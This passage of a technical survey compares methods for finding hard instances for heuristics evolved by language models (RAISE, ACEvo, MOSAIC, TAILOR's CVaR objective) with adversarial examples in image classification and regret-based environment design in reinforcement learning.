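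maximise over h: min over x′ in B(ε) of score(h, x′),

where B(ε) contains every instance within a distance ε of at least one of the training instances. The distance between two instances is the average absolute difference between the n numbers that describe them:

d(a, b) = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

For bin packing, these numbers describe the distribution of item sizes. If they are the shares of items of each size from 1 to 200, two distributions can differ by at most 2/200, or 0.01. A limit of 0.002 would then let the attack move up to 20% of the items to other sizes. A limit of 0.010, the largest that Liu and colleagues tried, would not restrict the attack.

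The attack has four steps.

1. **Encode a change.** A list of 18 numbers between 0 and 1 describes each candidate. Nine of them are weights for nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items, mostly large items or two separate clusters. Subtracting 0.5 from each weight lets the attack remove a shape as well as add it. Eight numbers set details such as the position of a peak, and the last changes the number of items by up to 10%. The program adds the weighted shapes to the average training distribution.
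2. **Project it into the permitted set.** If the new distribution p is too far from the nearest training instance b, the program moves it back along a straight line until the distance is exactly ε:

   p′ = b + (ε / max(ε, d(p, b))) × (p − b).

3. **Search.** The program starts with eight random lists, draws an instance from each resulting distribution, and runs the current best heuristic on it. It keeps the four lists that gave the worst results, recombines them and adds noise. It does this for four generations.
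4. **Return to the heuristics.** The worst instance joins the set used for scoring, and the program re-scores every heuristic. The language model then writes new heuristics for five generations before the next attack.

To illustrate the projection, suppose there are four item sizes with training shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attack proposes 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The distance is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4)/4 = 0.25. With a limit of 0.05, the program makes only a fifth of each change, which gives 0.34, 0.26, 0.22 and 0.18.

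The attack tries only about 32 instances each time, compared with 15,000 evaluations in each first-stage search by Fravel and colleagues. It uses no language model, and Liu and colleagues put its share of the total computation below 20%.

RAISE departs from its stated aim by ranking heuristics on their average result over the training instances and the instances found by the attack. Liu and colleagues found that ranking them by their single worst result could make the search unstable, because one odd instance could decide the ranking. With five training instances, the first bad instance found counts for only a sixth of the score.

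### Results on bin packing

The table shows waste, which is the number of bins used beyond the theoretical minimum, as a percentage of that minimum. Each instance has 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200. EoH (Evolution of Heuristics) searches without an attack. EoH-S is a later version that trains on 128 varied instances instead of five.

| Method | Average | Exponential | Lognormal | Normal | Triangular | Uniform |
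|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit (hand-written) | 1.948 | 0.300 | 1.914 | 2.803 | 3.006 | 1.717 |
| EoH | 4.776 | 5.303 | 1.321 | 6.308 | 5.765 | 5.182 |
| EoH-S | 1.828 | 0.436 | 1.334 | 3.010 | 2.043 | 2.318 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.001 | 2.859 | 3.435 | 0.822 | 4.225 | 1.997 | 3.814 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.002 | 1.671 | 0.314 | 1.253 | 2.914 | 1.919 | 1.954 |
| RAISE, ε = 0.005 | 2.021 | 0.273 | 1.011 | 3.402 | 2.636 | 2.785 |
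| RAISE, ε = 0.010 | 1.930 | 0.354 | 2.062 | 2.763 | 2.803 | 1.670 |

On average, all four RAISE settings waste much less than EoH, but only two of them beat Best Fit. The other two, ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.005, do worse than Best Fit. Even the best setting beats it on only two of the five distributions, lognormal and triangular. The results also rise and fall as ε grows, so luck in individual searches may matter as much as the limit itself.

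Liu and colleagues write that existing methods degrade by up to 19 times under distribution shift. That figure is EoH's 5.303% on exponential sizes divided by RAISE's 0.273% on the same instances, so it compares two methods and doesn't measure how much either one degrades. Best Fit beats EoH on these instances by almost as much as RAISE does.

The paper's ablation study gives better evidence that the attack helps. Averaged over twelve combinations of instance size and bin capacity, waste was 1.95% with the full system and 3.60% without the attack. It was 3.98% when the attack changed the distribution directly instead of using the nine shapes, so a badly designed attack may be worse than none. The evidence for the distance limit is confusing. The paper describes two variants without the limit in nearly the same terms, but one had 2.01% waste, hardly worse than the full system, and the other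 had 5.96%.

RAISE's best bin-packing heuristic is close to Best Fit. It favours full bins and tight fits and gives a large bonus for filling a bin exactly. It also counts how many more items, each 60% as large as the current one, would fit into the remaining space. Most of these terms depend on ratios rather than absolute sizes, which probably helps when the item sizes change. The gains were smaller on the other problems. RAISE's schedules for 20 machines were about 1.2% shorter than EoH's, and EoH did slightly better on the largest vehicle-routing problems.

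### Evolving the instances as programs

RAISE changes a few numbers within a limit. *ACEvo*, also circulated as EALG, sets no such limit and has a language model write the instance generators as well as the heuristics. For the TSP, a generator is a program that outputs tables of distances for 20 to 1,000 cities, and a heuristic is a function that marks the legs a local search should avoid.

The system keeps ten heuristics and ten instance generators, and alternates between them for 20 rounds. It first runs every heuristic on instances from every generator. The language model then rewrites the heuristics to do better on the hardest instances, and rewrites the generators to produce instances on which the improved heuristics do worse. After each rewrite, the model compares the old and new programs and writes a short note on what changed, which goes into later prompts. Early generators set distances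 at random. Later ones used different structures for different instance sizes, such as bottlenecks for medium instances and nested layouts for large ones.

ACEvo's instances were much harder than standard maps for every heuristic in the comparison. At 400 cities, the gap for heuristics from ReEvo, another system of this kind, rose from 0.81% on standard maps to 7.3% on ACEvo's instances, while the gap for ACEvo's own heuristic rose from 0.86% to 5.5%. The advantage of ACEvo's heuristic shrank as the instances grew, and at 1,000 cities its gap was 7.67%, compared with 7.79% for KGLS, a hand-designed method.

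ACEvo's heuristic had an advantage in that test because it had evolved against the same family of generators. On public benchmark instances, which are a fairer test, it had the smallest gap, or tied for it, on 13 of the 14 instances with more than 1,000 cities. The paper says it was best on every benchmark instance, but the paper's own results show ReEvo with a smaller gap on some, such as a280 (0.30% against ACEvo's 0.66%). In an ablation with ten runs per variant, removing the adversarial feedback raised the heuristics' gap from 8.1% to 11.4%.

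### Specialists for different regions

A single heuristic may not handle every instance that such a search finds. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) therefore evolves a collection of specialised heuristics. It uses a grid of structural features like the one in MAP-Elites, but each cell holds up to three instances, the heuristic that does best on them, and the language model's notes on what works there.

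1. Pick two heuristics, preferring pairs whose cells lie far apart on the grid.
2. Ask the language model for a program that creates and alters instances for this pair. Run it for up to ten generations, keeping the 50 instances with the highest ratio of the first heuristic's cost to the second's. Then search in the opposite direction.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts from an instance's features which heuristic will win. Use it to place the new instances in the grid, and check each predicted winner by running both heuristics.
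4. Have the language model explain why each heuristic wins where it does, then write new heuristics that combine the two or adapt one to a neglected region. A new heuristic competes only in nearby cells, so poor results elsewhere don't eliminate it.

If one direction of the search in step 2 finds no instance that favours the weaker heuristic, the stronger one replaces it in all its cells without further tests. This saves computation but relies on a short search to establish that no such instance exists.

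At the end, a program picks a small team from the grid by repeatedly adding the heuristic that most improves the team's best answers, on average, across separate validation instances. The user runs the whole team and keeps the best answer. On 200-city maps with four kinds of layout, teams of five from MOSAIC had an average gap of 10.96%, compared with 14.05% for the best competing teams of five. The gaps are so large because these heuristics build a tour in one pass.

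The evolved instances were harder than those from older methods. On 50-city maps, five classical heuristics had an average gap of 182% on MOSAIC's instances, compared with 148% on instances from the quality-diversity search of Bossek and Neumann. Both searches ran the heuristics the same number of times. When the language model wrote instances directly, without the evolutionary loop, the average gap was 141%.

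The grid contributed more to MOSAIC's better heuristics than the harder instances did. Keeping the original instances throughout the search increased the heuristics' average gap by 7%, from 9.57% to 10.24%, while replacing the grid with an ordinary population increased it by 37%. Gungordu and colleagues explain that an ordinary population discards heuristics that excel in one region but do badly on average.

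### A failure that harder instances did not fix

Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, argue that the average score is the real problem. Their system, TAILOR, replaces that score and leaves the search for heuristics unchanged. They compared it with RAISE and several other methods on recorded requests to language models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

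Requests arrive one at a time, and a heuristic must accept or reject each one without knowing how many will follow. Accepted requests use up a fixed capacity, and the aim is to maximise their total value. The baseline accepts requests in order of arrival until no more fit. Karimi and colleagues ran five independent searches for each method, developing heuristics on two days of records and testing them on five later days. The table shows averages over the five searches. The first and last columns are percentages of the baseline's average value, and a positive number in the last column is a loss.

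| What the search minimises | Average gain | Streams worse than baseline | Average loss on worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost difference from baseline | 29.8 | 7.5% | +9.2 |
| The same, with a search for hard streams | 39.0 | 10.4% | +12.2 |
| RAISE | 35.5 | 7.4% | +8.6 |
| 95th percentile of the difference | 12.3 | 0.2% | −4.1 |
| 99th percentile of the difference | 8.7 | under 0.01% | −4.6 |
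| TAILOR: average of the worst 5% of differences | 12.3 | under 0.01% | −6.0 |

RAISE's heuristics did worse than the baseline on 7.4% of streams, while TAILOR's did worse on fewer than 0.01%. But RAISE's average gain was nearly three times as large as TAILOR's, so an operator who cares only about total value over many streams would choose RAISE.

The losses were concentrated in short streams. Heuristics developed for average performance rejected low-value requests and held capacity for more valuable ones. This works in long streams, where better requests arrive and fill the space, but a short stream ends while capacity is still free. TAILOR's heuristics limit how much they reject at the start, much like an existing hand-designed rule. That rule never did worse than the baseline in these tests, but its average gain was only 6.2%.

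### Conditional value at risk

TAILOR's score is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the difference in cost between a new heuristic H′ and the baseline H:

Δ(x) = cost(H′, x) − cost(H, x).

A negative difference is an improvement. When the aim is to maximise value, as with the Azure requests, the cost is the negative of the value. The CVaR at level β is the average of the worst 1 − β share of the differences, so at β = 0.95 it is the average of the worst 5%.

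Suppose a new heuristic has these differences on twenty instances: −10 on fifteen of them, −2 on three, and 4 and 30 on the last two. The average is −6.1, which looks good. At β = 0.9, the CVaR is the average of the worst two, (4 + 30)/2 = 17. The 90th percentile, the eighteenth of the twenty values in ascending order, is −2. It stays at −2 even if the 30 becomes 300, while the CVaR rises to 152. A second heuristic has a difference of −4 on eighteen instances and −1 on two, so its average is −3.7 and its CVaR is −1. A search that minimises CVaR would therefore select the second heuristic, whereas minimising the average would select the first despite its occasional large loss.

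A negative CVaR also proves something about the distance to the optimum, which nobody has to compute. Here the gap is the plain difference between a heuristic's cost and the optimal cost, without dividing by the latter. On every instance,

cost(H′, x) − opt(x) = [cost(H, x) − opt(x)] + Δ(x).

Of the twenty instances, take the two on which the new heuristic has the largest gaps. Their average new gap equals their average old gap plus their average difference. Their average old gap cannot exceed the average of the two largest old gaps. Likewise, their average difference cannot exceed the average of the two largest differences. Therefore

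CVaR(new gap) ≤ CVaR(old gap) + CVaR(Δ).

Calculating Δ requires only running both heuristics. If CVaR(Δ) is negative, the new heuristic's worst gaps are smaller on average than the baseline's. Its average cost must also be lower, because the average of all the differences is never greater than the average of the worst ones. The same inequalities hold for a whole distribution.

This guarantee does not hold for percentiles. Suppose the baseline's gap is 50 on two instances and 10 on the other eighteen. The new heuristic's gap is 30 larger on two of those eighteen and 1 smaller on every other instance. The 90th percentile of the differences is −1, yet the 90th percentile of the gap rises from 10 to 40.

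The guarantee can greatly understate the improvement. Karimi and colleagues checked it by solving 28,000 small server-placement instances exactly. The baseline's average gap on its worst 5% of instances was 2,173. The CVaR of the differences guaranteed a reduction of between 6 and 28 for the five new heuristics, while the true reductions were between 1,685 and 2,157. The smallest improvements are mostly uninformative about the largest gaps, because a heuristic cannot improve much where the baseline is already near the optimum.

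A negative CVaR at level 0.95 is impossible if the baseline is optimal on more than 5% of instances. Karimi and colleagues therefore dropped a machine-scheduling problem where the baseline matched a lower bound on the optimum, and so was optimal, on 35.5% of instances.

### Certifying the final heuristic

A negative CVaR on a sample could be luck. After each search, Karimi and colleagues therefore ran the chosen heuristic on about 28,000 new instances and calculated an upper limit on the true CVaR that holds with 99% confidence. A sample of this size could miss the worst 0.9% of outcomes, so the calculation sets each of these to the largest possible loss, M. As a result, M has about 18% of the weight in the limit on the average of the worst 5%.

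They had to derive M by hand for each program. When all the data are available in advance, a program can also run the baseline and return the better of the two answers. It then never does worse than the baseline, so M is zero. All five new heuristics for packing known items do this. An online heuristic cannot undo its earlier decisions, so its M may be large.

They certified 24 of the 35 heuristics, from five searches on each of seven problems.

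| Problem | Baseline | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting Azure requests | Order of arrival | 5 of 5 |
| Packing virtual machines on Azure | Fullest machine first | 5 of 5 |
| Packing items with two dimensions, all known | First fit | 5 of 5 |
| Routing network traffic | Shortest path | 4 of 5 |
| Placing servers near clients | Greedy | 3 of 5 |
| Matching pairs as they arrive | Accept if both are free | 2 of 5 |
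| Packing items with two dimensions as they arrive | First fit | 0 of 5 |

For virtual machines, Karimi and colleagues tested every instance in a finite collection, so that result needs no confidence limit. The certificates cover cost but not running time, and many of the server-placement heuristics exceeded their time limit on new instances. Obtaining a certificate also depends on which language model writes the heuristic. Claude Opus 5 wrote the heuristics in the table, while GPT-4o-mini produced no certifiable heuristics in 150 runs.

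### Harder instances or a different objective?

The Azure comparison is an imperfect test of RAISE, because TAILOR's developers ran it and had to adapt RAISE to a new problem. Their version of the attack changed the values of requests but not the length of each stream, so it could not have produced the short streams where the failures occurred. The original attack would not have done much better, since it changes the length by at most 10%.

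However, the search for hard streams in the table considered Azure streams of any length, and its heuristics still did worse than the baseline on 10.4% of test streams. If a heuristic fails on short streams but makes up the loss on long ones, its ranking changes little. The result is fairly strong evidence that harder instances are not enough to prevent such failures when the score is an average.

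Another experiment kept TAILOR's score fixed and varied how the language model organised its search. With Claude Opus 5, the four approaches differed by only about 6% in how much they improved the worst results. One of them added adversarial instances, and another built specialists for different regions. Once the score measured rare losses, adding harder instances seems to have made little difference.

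The best evidence that harder instances help comes from the 2025 study of LLM-written heuristics, which has the same first author as TAILOR. Karimi and colleagues started from Microsoft's traffic-routing rule and used MetaOpt to find demands on which it fails. Their system, Robusta, gives the language model some of these demands and explanations of what the rule did wrong, then develops a separate heuristic for each of five regions. On 1,500 test cases, Robusta's largest gap was 0.5% of the original rule's, compared with 14% for FunSearch.

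But Robusta also changed the objective. It keeps a new heuristic only if the heuristic reduces the worst gap on the training cases or differs enough from the others. We therefore can't tell from its result how much of the effect comes from harder instances and how much from a score that penalises rare failures. The search for bad demands targeted only the original rule, so the new heuristics may have weaknesses that nobody looked for.

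Scoring by the worst case does not always work either. Karimi and colleagues tried it for TAILOR on small instances, where they could measure gaps to the optimum. The resulting heuristics did worse than the baseline on 11% of larger instances of online two-dimensional packing, compared with 0.08% for heuristics developed with CVaR.

RAISE and TAILOR also address different risks. RAISE is meant to prepare a heuristic for distributions missing from its training set, and its bin-packing tests measure performance on such distributions. TAILOR reduces rare losses on a distribution for which the developer already has samples. Its certificates apply only to that distribution, and Karimi and colleagues leave other distributions to future work. CVaR would not have helped with short streams if the training records had contained none, because it is calculated only from instances that are run.

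For a known workload, the evidence favours changing the objective first. For an unfamiliar one, a search such as RAISE can supply instances missing from the records, and a developer can also score heuristics on those instances with CVaR instead of the average. A useful experiment would combine the search with CVaR scoring, let the attack change stream lengths freely, and test the heuristics on both later Azure records and a different workload.

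## Comparison with adversarial examples in other fields

Much of the method behind the attacks described so far comes from research on image classifiers. These networks classify ordinary photographs very accurately but can give confident wrong answers when a photograph is changed too slightly for a person to see. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause such an error.

### Small changes to images

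Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced one of the simplest attacks. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces their best-known example, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" and then, after an invisible change, "gibbon". The attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than a small limit ε:

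|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

A limit like this is called a norm bound. For the panda, ε matched the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can record. Current benchmarks allow several times as much. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists limits of 8/255 of the brightness range for the small CIFAR-10 images and 4/255 for ImageNet photographs.

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the full ε, up or down, whichever increases the network's loss:

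x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this works because many tiny effects add up. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its weight, it adds 0.0001, and the score rises by 1. With random signs the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.01.

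On handwritten digits, one such step with ε = 0.25 raised a network's error rate from about 1% to 89.4%. Training on attacked images cut the error rate under attack to 17.9%, while training on images with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more.

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. It starts at a random point within the limit, then repeatedly follows the gradient and cuts any excessive change back to the limit (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*). Geisler and colleagues attacked NeuroSAT with a variant that limits the total change in the formula's literals.

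### How hard instances differ

Someone who changes an image has to assume that the correct label stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this assumption to a labeller that copies labels from nearby points. They defend ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, by noting that pixels in digit images are nearly all ink or no ink, so people can still read the result. In optimisation, by contrast, the problem definition determines the correct answer, so a sound perturbation or an exact solver can establish it without human judgement.

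The size limit therefore protects the label of an image, but for formulas and maps it only sets the distance from the training data. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe a standard check on attacks, which is to raise ε until the classifier does no better than guessing, because an attack that never gets that far must be faulty. A perfect SAT solver would be right at any ε, so this check cannot show that an attack on a solver is faulty. For a tour network, a searcher could instead remove the limit and check that the attack finds maps on which the network does at least as badly as on the known ones, such as the two-row maps.

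Geisler and colleagues also argue that adversarial instances are not anomalies, because every one is a valid problem, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues describe their attacked images as inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally. The instances are indeed valid, but a valid instance may never occur in use either. For example, a formula can describe an electronic circuit with a few clauses for each component. Deleting a literal gives another valid formula, but it may not describe any circuit that an engineer would build.

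Geisler and colleagues reply that the instances met in practice are usually unknown, and that the aim is a solver that works on all of them. This is a good argument for a general-purpose solver, but a much weaker one for a courier company that plans routes in one city and has years of records. Showing that a failure matters to such a company requires comparing the instance with those records. In the traffic-routing study by Namyar and colleagues, restricting the search to realistic demands hardly reduced the gap. The short Azure streams on which some evolved heuristics failed came from real requests. Both findings are better evidence of practical risk than the fact that an instance is valid.

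How often a failure occurs matters too. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A directed search might find the failure quickly, but a company that solves 1,000 instances a day would encounter it about once in 2,700 years, unless someone deliberately chose inputs to trigger it.

Some research on images does assume such an opponent, for example a spammer trying to get past a filter. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers may also attack a model to estimate its worst case or to compare it with people. Work on hard instances is mostly about the worst case, since few people would gain from giving a courier a list of addresses that is hard to plan a route for. An opponent is more plausible where outsiders supply the input, as customers of a cloud service do. If there is no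 opponent, developers can use gradients, source code and reference solvers without considering whether an opponent would have access to them. Geisler and colleagues note that even if there is an opponent, developers have the advantage of knowing the network's weights.

The two fields also measure severity differently. An image label, like a SAT verdict, is right or wrong, so researchers who attack image classifiers report either accuracy under attack or the smallest change that causes an error. A tour's optimality gap, however, can be small or very large. An attack on an image can stop at the first wrong label, but a search for a large gap could always continue looking for a larger one. The worst gap found is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much searching was done.

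### Procedural Adversarial Learning

The closest counterpart in computer vision does not start from existing images. Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, search the settings of a program that draws scenes. The program turns a list of numbers u, each between 0 and 1, into an image and its correct label. The numbers control such things as lighting, layout, shape and pose. Since the program places every object itself, it knows the right answer for every image. The aim is to train a network with a small worst-case error,

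W = max over u of error(network, u).

The network's four tasks are to estimate the angle of a curved surface at every pixel, mark the pixels that belong to chairs in a simple room, do the same in a crowded room, and locate a person's joints. The training method, Simple-PAT, uses CMA-ES, one of the black-box optimisers that Fravel and colleagues used to find instances that slow solvers down.

1. Draw 32 scenes at random from the whole space and 14 from each of 16 separate CMA-ES searches, 256 in total.
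2. Run the network on all the scenes and measure its errors.
3. Train the network on the same 256 scenes, so that no drawing is wasted.
4. After every second batch, move each search towards the settings that produced the largest errors.
5. Every 40 batches, restart a quarter of the searches, choosing those that find small errors or are close to another search.

The network changes after every batch, so a scene that is hard now may soon be easy. Combining two batches before each update makes a search less likely to focus on a weakness that is about to disappear. The restarts prevent all the searches from gathering around one kind of scene. Training lasts 20,000 batches, or 5.12 million scenes.

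To test the result, Nugent and Deng trained 25 networks for each task, using five random starts for each of five training methods. They attacked every network with six searches of a million queries each, for a total of 150 million queries per task. They then tried the worst scenes found for each network on the other 24. The table shows the average worst errors. The chair tasks use cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

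| Task | Parameters | Uniform training | Best other baseline | Simple-PAT | Reduction against uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface angle, degrees | 25 | 43.4 | 37.4 | 27 | 1.63-fold |
| Chairs, simple room | 13 | 4.78 | 3.21 | 2.16 | 2.22-fold |
| Chairs, crowded room | 69 | 2.50 | 2.23 | 0.87 | 2.87-fold |
| Joint position, mm | 49 | 742 | 691 | 389 | 1.91-fold |

The geometric mean of the four reductions is 2.11. The other baselines draw scenes at random but give more weight to the hardest ones. One trains only on the worst 5% of each batch, applying the CVaR score that TAILOR uses for heuristics. Simple-PAT reduces the worst error by a factor of 1.75 compared with the best of these baselines on each task. This is good evidence that searching for hard scenes helps more than reweighting random ones. During training on the surface task, Simple-PAT drew scenes from the most heavily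 sampled 0.1% of the space 176 times as often as uniform training would.

The improvement came with lower accuracy on typical scenes. The median error in joint position rose from 16 to 27 mm, although this increase is small next to the 353 mm reduction in the worst error. Training was also unstable. On the surface task, 2 of 15 further networks still had worst errors above 40 degrees. Other Simple-PAT networks had an average error of only 15.7 degrees on the scenes that produced these errors, so the failures were partly specific to one training run.

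Large networks that had not trained on these scenes failed badly too. SAM 3D Body, which estimates body poses, had a median error of 68 mm and a worst error of over a metre. Nugent and Deng leave open whether resisting attacks on drawn scenes makes a network more reliable on real photographs. The same question of relevance arises for valid but unusual optimisation instances.

A similar loop could train a tour network, but the shortest tour of a newly drawn map is usually unknown, except in patterned families such as the two-row maps, where it follows from the geometry. The vision tasks also had to be designed carefully so that every scene could be solved. If furniture could hide the chair completely, a search for large errors would find pictures that nobody could label, so the program limits how much of a chair other objects may cover.

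### Regret in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, faces this problem in a more severe form. The agent might learn to walk through mazes, where each maze layout is called a level. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, explain that if a second program designs levels to minimise the agent's reward, it walls off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from a maze it cannot solve.

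They replace low reward with regret, the shortfall from what is achievable:

regret(agent, level) = best achievable reward − agent's reward.

A maze whose goal is walled off has zero regret, because no agent could do better. Calculating regret requires the best achievable reward, which is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, to estimate it. The level designer's reward is the estimated regret, which is the antagonist's best reward minus the first agent's average. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1. If the antagonist reaches it and the first agent succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, the estimated regret is 0.75. If neither ever succeeds, it is zero. Agents also earn more for faster solutions, so the designer does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the first agent cannot. As the first agent improves, the designer has to make harder mazes.

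Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes designed by people. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against the reward-minimising designer and 0% for agents trained on random levels. In another maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%.

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, generate levels without the trained designer. Their method, ACCEL, keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret, makes small random edits to them, and adds the edited levels that also score highly. It starts with empty rooms and gradually builds complicated mazes. Its agents solved nearly all the held-out mazes, while the next-best method solved less than 80%. ACCEL relies on similar levels having similar regret, which may not hold for optimisation instances.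 For example, adding a few cities to one of the two-row maps can make it easy for a greedy rule.

Regret translates directly into the terms used for solvers. If the reward is the negative of the tour's length, then

regret(M, x) = cost(M, x) − opt(x), and gap(M, x) = regret(M, x) / opt(x).

Every map has a tour, so the counterpart of an unsolvable maze is a map on which every tour is long. A search that maximised only the length of the solver's tour would push the cities far apart and reveal nothing about the solver. Subtracting the optimal tour length removes most of this incentive, and dividing the difference by the optimal length removes the rest, because the resulting gap does not depend on the map's scale.

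The antagonist plays the same role as a second heuristic used in place of an exact solver, and its estimate likewise misses cases where both competitors fail in the same way. For tours, an exact solver can find these cases, at least on small maps. But Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that exact regret is intractable to compute for many reinforcement-learning tasks.

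Their study shows how a poor estimate can misdirect a search. ACCEL gives a level a high score when the agent does better than it predicted, but on a hard level the agent would tend to do worse than it predicted. Another common score uses the agent's best result so far, so it needs at least one success. In practice, both scores favour levels that the agent already solves most of the time.

Mead and colleagues propose a score based on missed opportunities. Suppose an agent's predicted reward is 0.3 at the start of a level but 0.8 after a few lucky moves. If the predictions are right and the level contains no randomness, a better agent could repeat those moves, so the regret is at least 0.5. The predictions can be too optimistic, which might give unsolvable levels high scores, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This excludes impossible levels,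 but it also excludes possible ones that are still too hard for the agent.

Even exact regret can be a poor guide to training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can stall once the designer offers only levels on which regret cannot fall further, even though the agent could still improve on other levels. A tour network could stall in the same way if it had too little capacity for some kind of map and its training concentrated on the maps with the largest gaps. Mixing in ordinary maps, as Zhang and colleagues do in their curriculum, should reduce this risk.

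### Weak attacks and false robustness

If an attack finds no failures, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. Researchers working on images have long mistaken weak attacks for robust models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that attackers evaded all ten detection methods in one early study, and later broke seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen more.

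One common cause is gradient masking, where a network is still vulnerable but its gradients no longer guide an attack to its weak points. One of the thirteen defences was a network whose internal activity jumped abruptly after tiny changes to the input, which made its gradients useless. An adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence, can get around this with a different loss or a gradient-free search. Nearly all thirteen defences had already been tested with supposedly adaptive attacks, but their developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it.

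Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend several checks:

- Report the attack's settings, and verify that doubling the number of steps does not find more failures.
- Try at least 10,000 random changes per input. If random changes or a gradient-free search beat the gradient attack, suspect gradient masking.
- Use several different kinds of attack, including some that played no part in training, and count the worst result for each input.

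Standard tools now automate part of the search for adversarial examples. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including one that needs no gradients, and runs them with fixed settings. The RobustBench leaderboard uses it to compare image classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity partly to its automatic convergence checks. But *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that AutoAttack greatly overestimates the robustness of defences that add a dummy class to the possible labels. AutoAttack pushes an image into the dummy class and counts this as a success, although it does not harm the defended system. A standard attack is therefore useful for comparing models but does not replace an adaptive one.

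Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but language models have begun to do so. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues found that the better of two automated attackers broke 21% of real defences. Models have become far better at programming since then.

Nugent and Deng's experiments show how much the choice of search matters even without gradients. On the surface task, testing a million random scenes found an average worst error of 8.2 degrees for the uniformly trained networks, while CMA-ES found 43.4 degrees. On the simple chair task, CMA-ES found an average worst error of 0.072 for the networks that had trained against a weaker version of it, but TuRBO, which was not used in training, found 1.71. With CMA-ES alone, Simple-PAT would have appeared to reduce the worst error 63-fold, but the full attack showed a 2.2-fold reduction.

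The design of the search space can also hide failures. In an early version of the chair program, any small change to an object's position also changed its colour unpredictably, so the searches had no smooth path to follow. Attacking each Simple-PAT network separately gave an average worst error of 1.13. Also testing each network on the worst scenes found for other networks raised this to 3.11. The encoding of an optimisation instance could hide failures from a search in the same way.

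Solver studies have adopted these practices unevenly. Fravel and colleagues follow most of them by stating their budgets, using a strong random baseline and testing a varied set of optimisers. However, the optimisers they test are conventional solvers, which nobody had trained to resist the search.

Geisler and colleagues mainly compare their attack with a weak baseline, a single random change that uses the whole budget. Their separate test with up to 20,000 random attempts per formula is much stronger. Their attack on the tour network ConvTSP maximises the error in its predicted legs, rather than the gap. Tramèr and colleagues warn against such a loss because it can be high even when the attack fails. A black-box search that scores maps by their gap would be a better test.

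Liu and colleagues compared their attack on multi-objective solvers with ROCO and with instances from four fixed distributions, three of them skewed. These comparisons are useful, but they don't show what random search could achieve with the same computing time.

Tests of retrained solvers have the largest gaps in method. Li and Zhang tested their retrained networks on fixed sets of maps and did not search for new failures. Zhou and colleagues attacked their retrained team again, but with a single gradient step. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on a one-step attack, because a network can learn to resist it by masking its gradients. A stronger test would search over city coordinates without using gradients, for a stated number of evaluations, and compare the worst map it finds with the worst of the same number of random maps.

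## Comparison with tests under distribution shift

Researchers more often test a learned optimiser without a search, by scoring it on a fixed set of instances from outside its training distribution, such as clustered maps, larger maps or instances from a public library. They choose the set without knowing where the solver does badly. Every solver gets the same instances, so results are easy to compare.

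### Averages and worst cases

For a test set of m instances, the usual result is the average gap,

average = (gap(M, x₁) + … + gap(M, xₘ)) / m.

Averaging a solver's gap over a random sample of instances from a named population, such as the output of one clustered-map generator, estimates its average gap on that population. Quadrupling the sample halves the typical error. The gap on the worst instance found by a search is instead a lower bound on the worst-case gap, and searching for longer can only raise that bound. This gap doesn't indicate the average, because the search selects instances with large gaps.

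The largest gap in a test set is also a lower bound on the worst case, but usually a weak one. If a solver fails badly on 1% of a population, a random sample of 29 instances has a 25% chance of including such a failure, and a sample of 228 has a 90% chance. Rare failures also barely affect the average gap. A 90% gap on one map in a thousand raises it by only 0.09 percentage points.

Public libraries of test problems are not random samples from any population. TSPLIB, the best-known library of tour problems, mixes drilling plans, maps of real towns and artificial layouts. Solvers' average performance on it is a fair basis for comparing them, but no statistical formula connects that average to performance on the routes a particular courier will drive next year.

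### Separating size from layout

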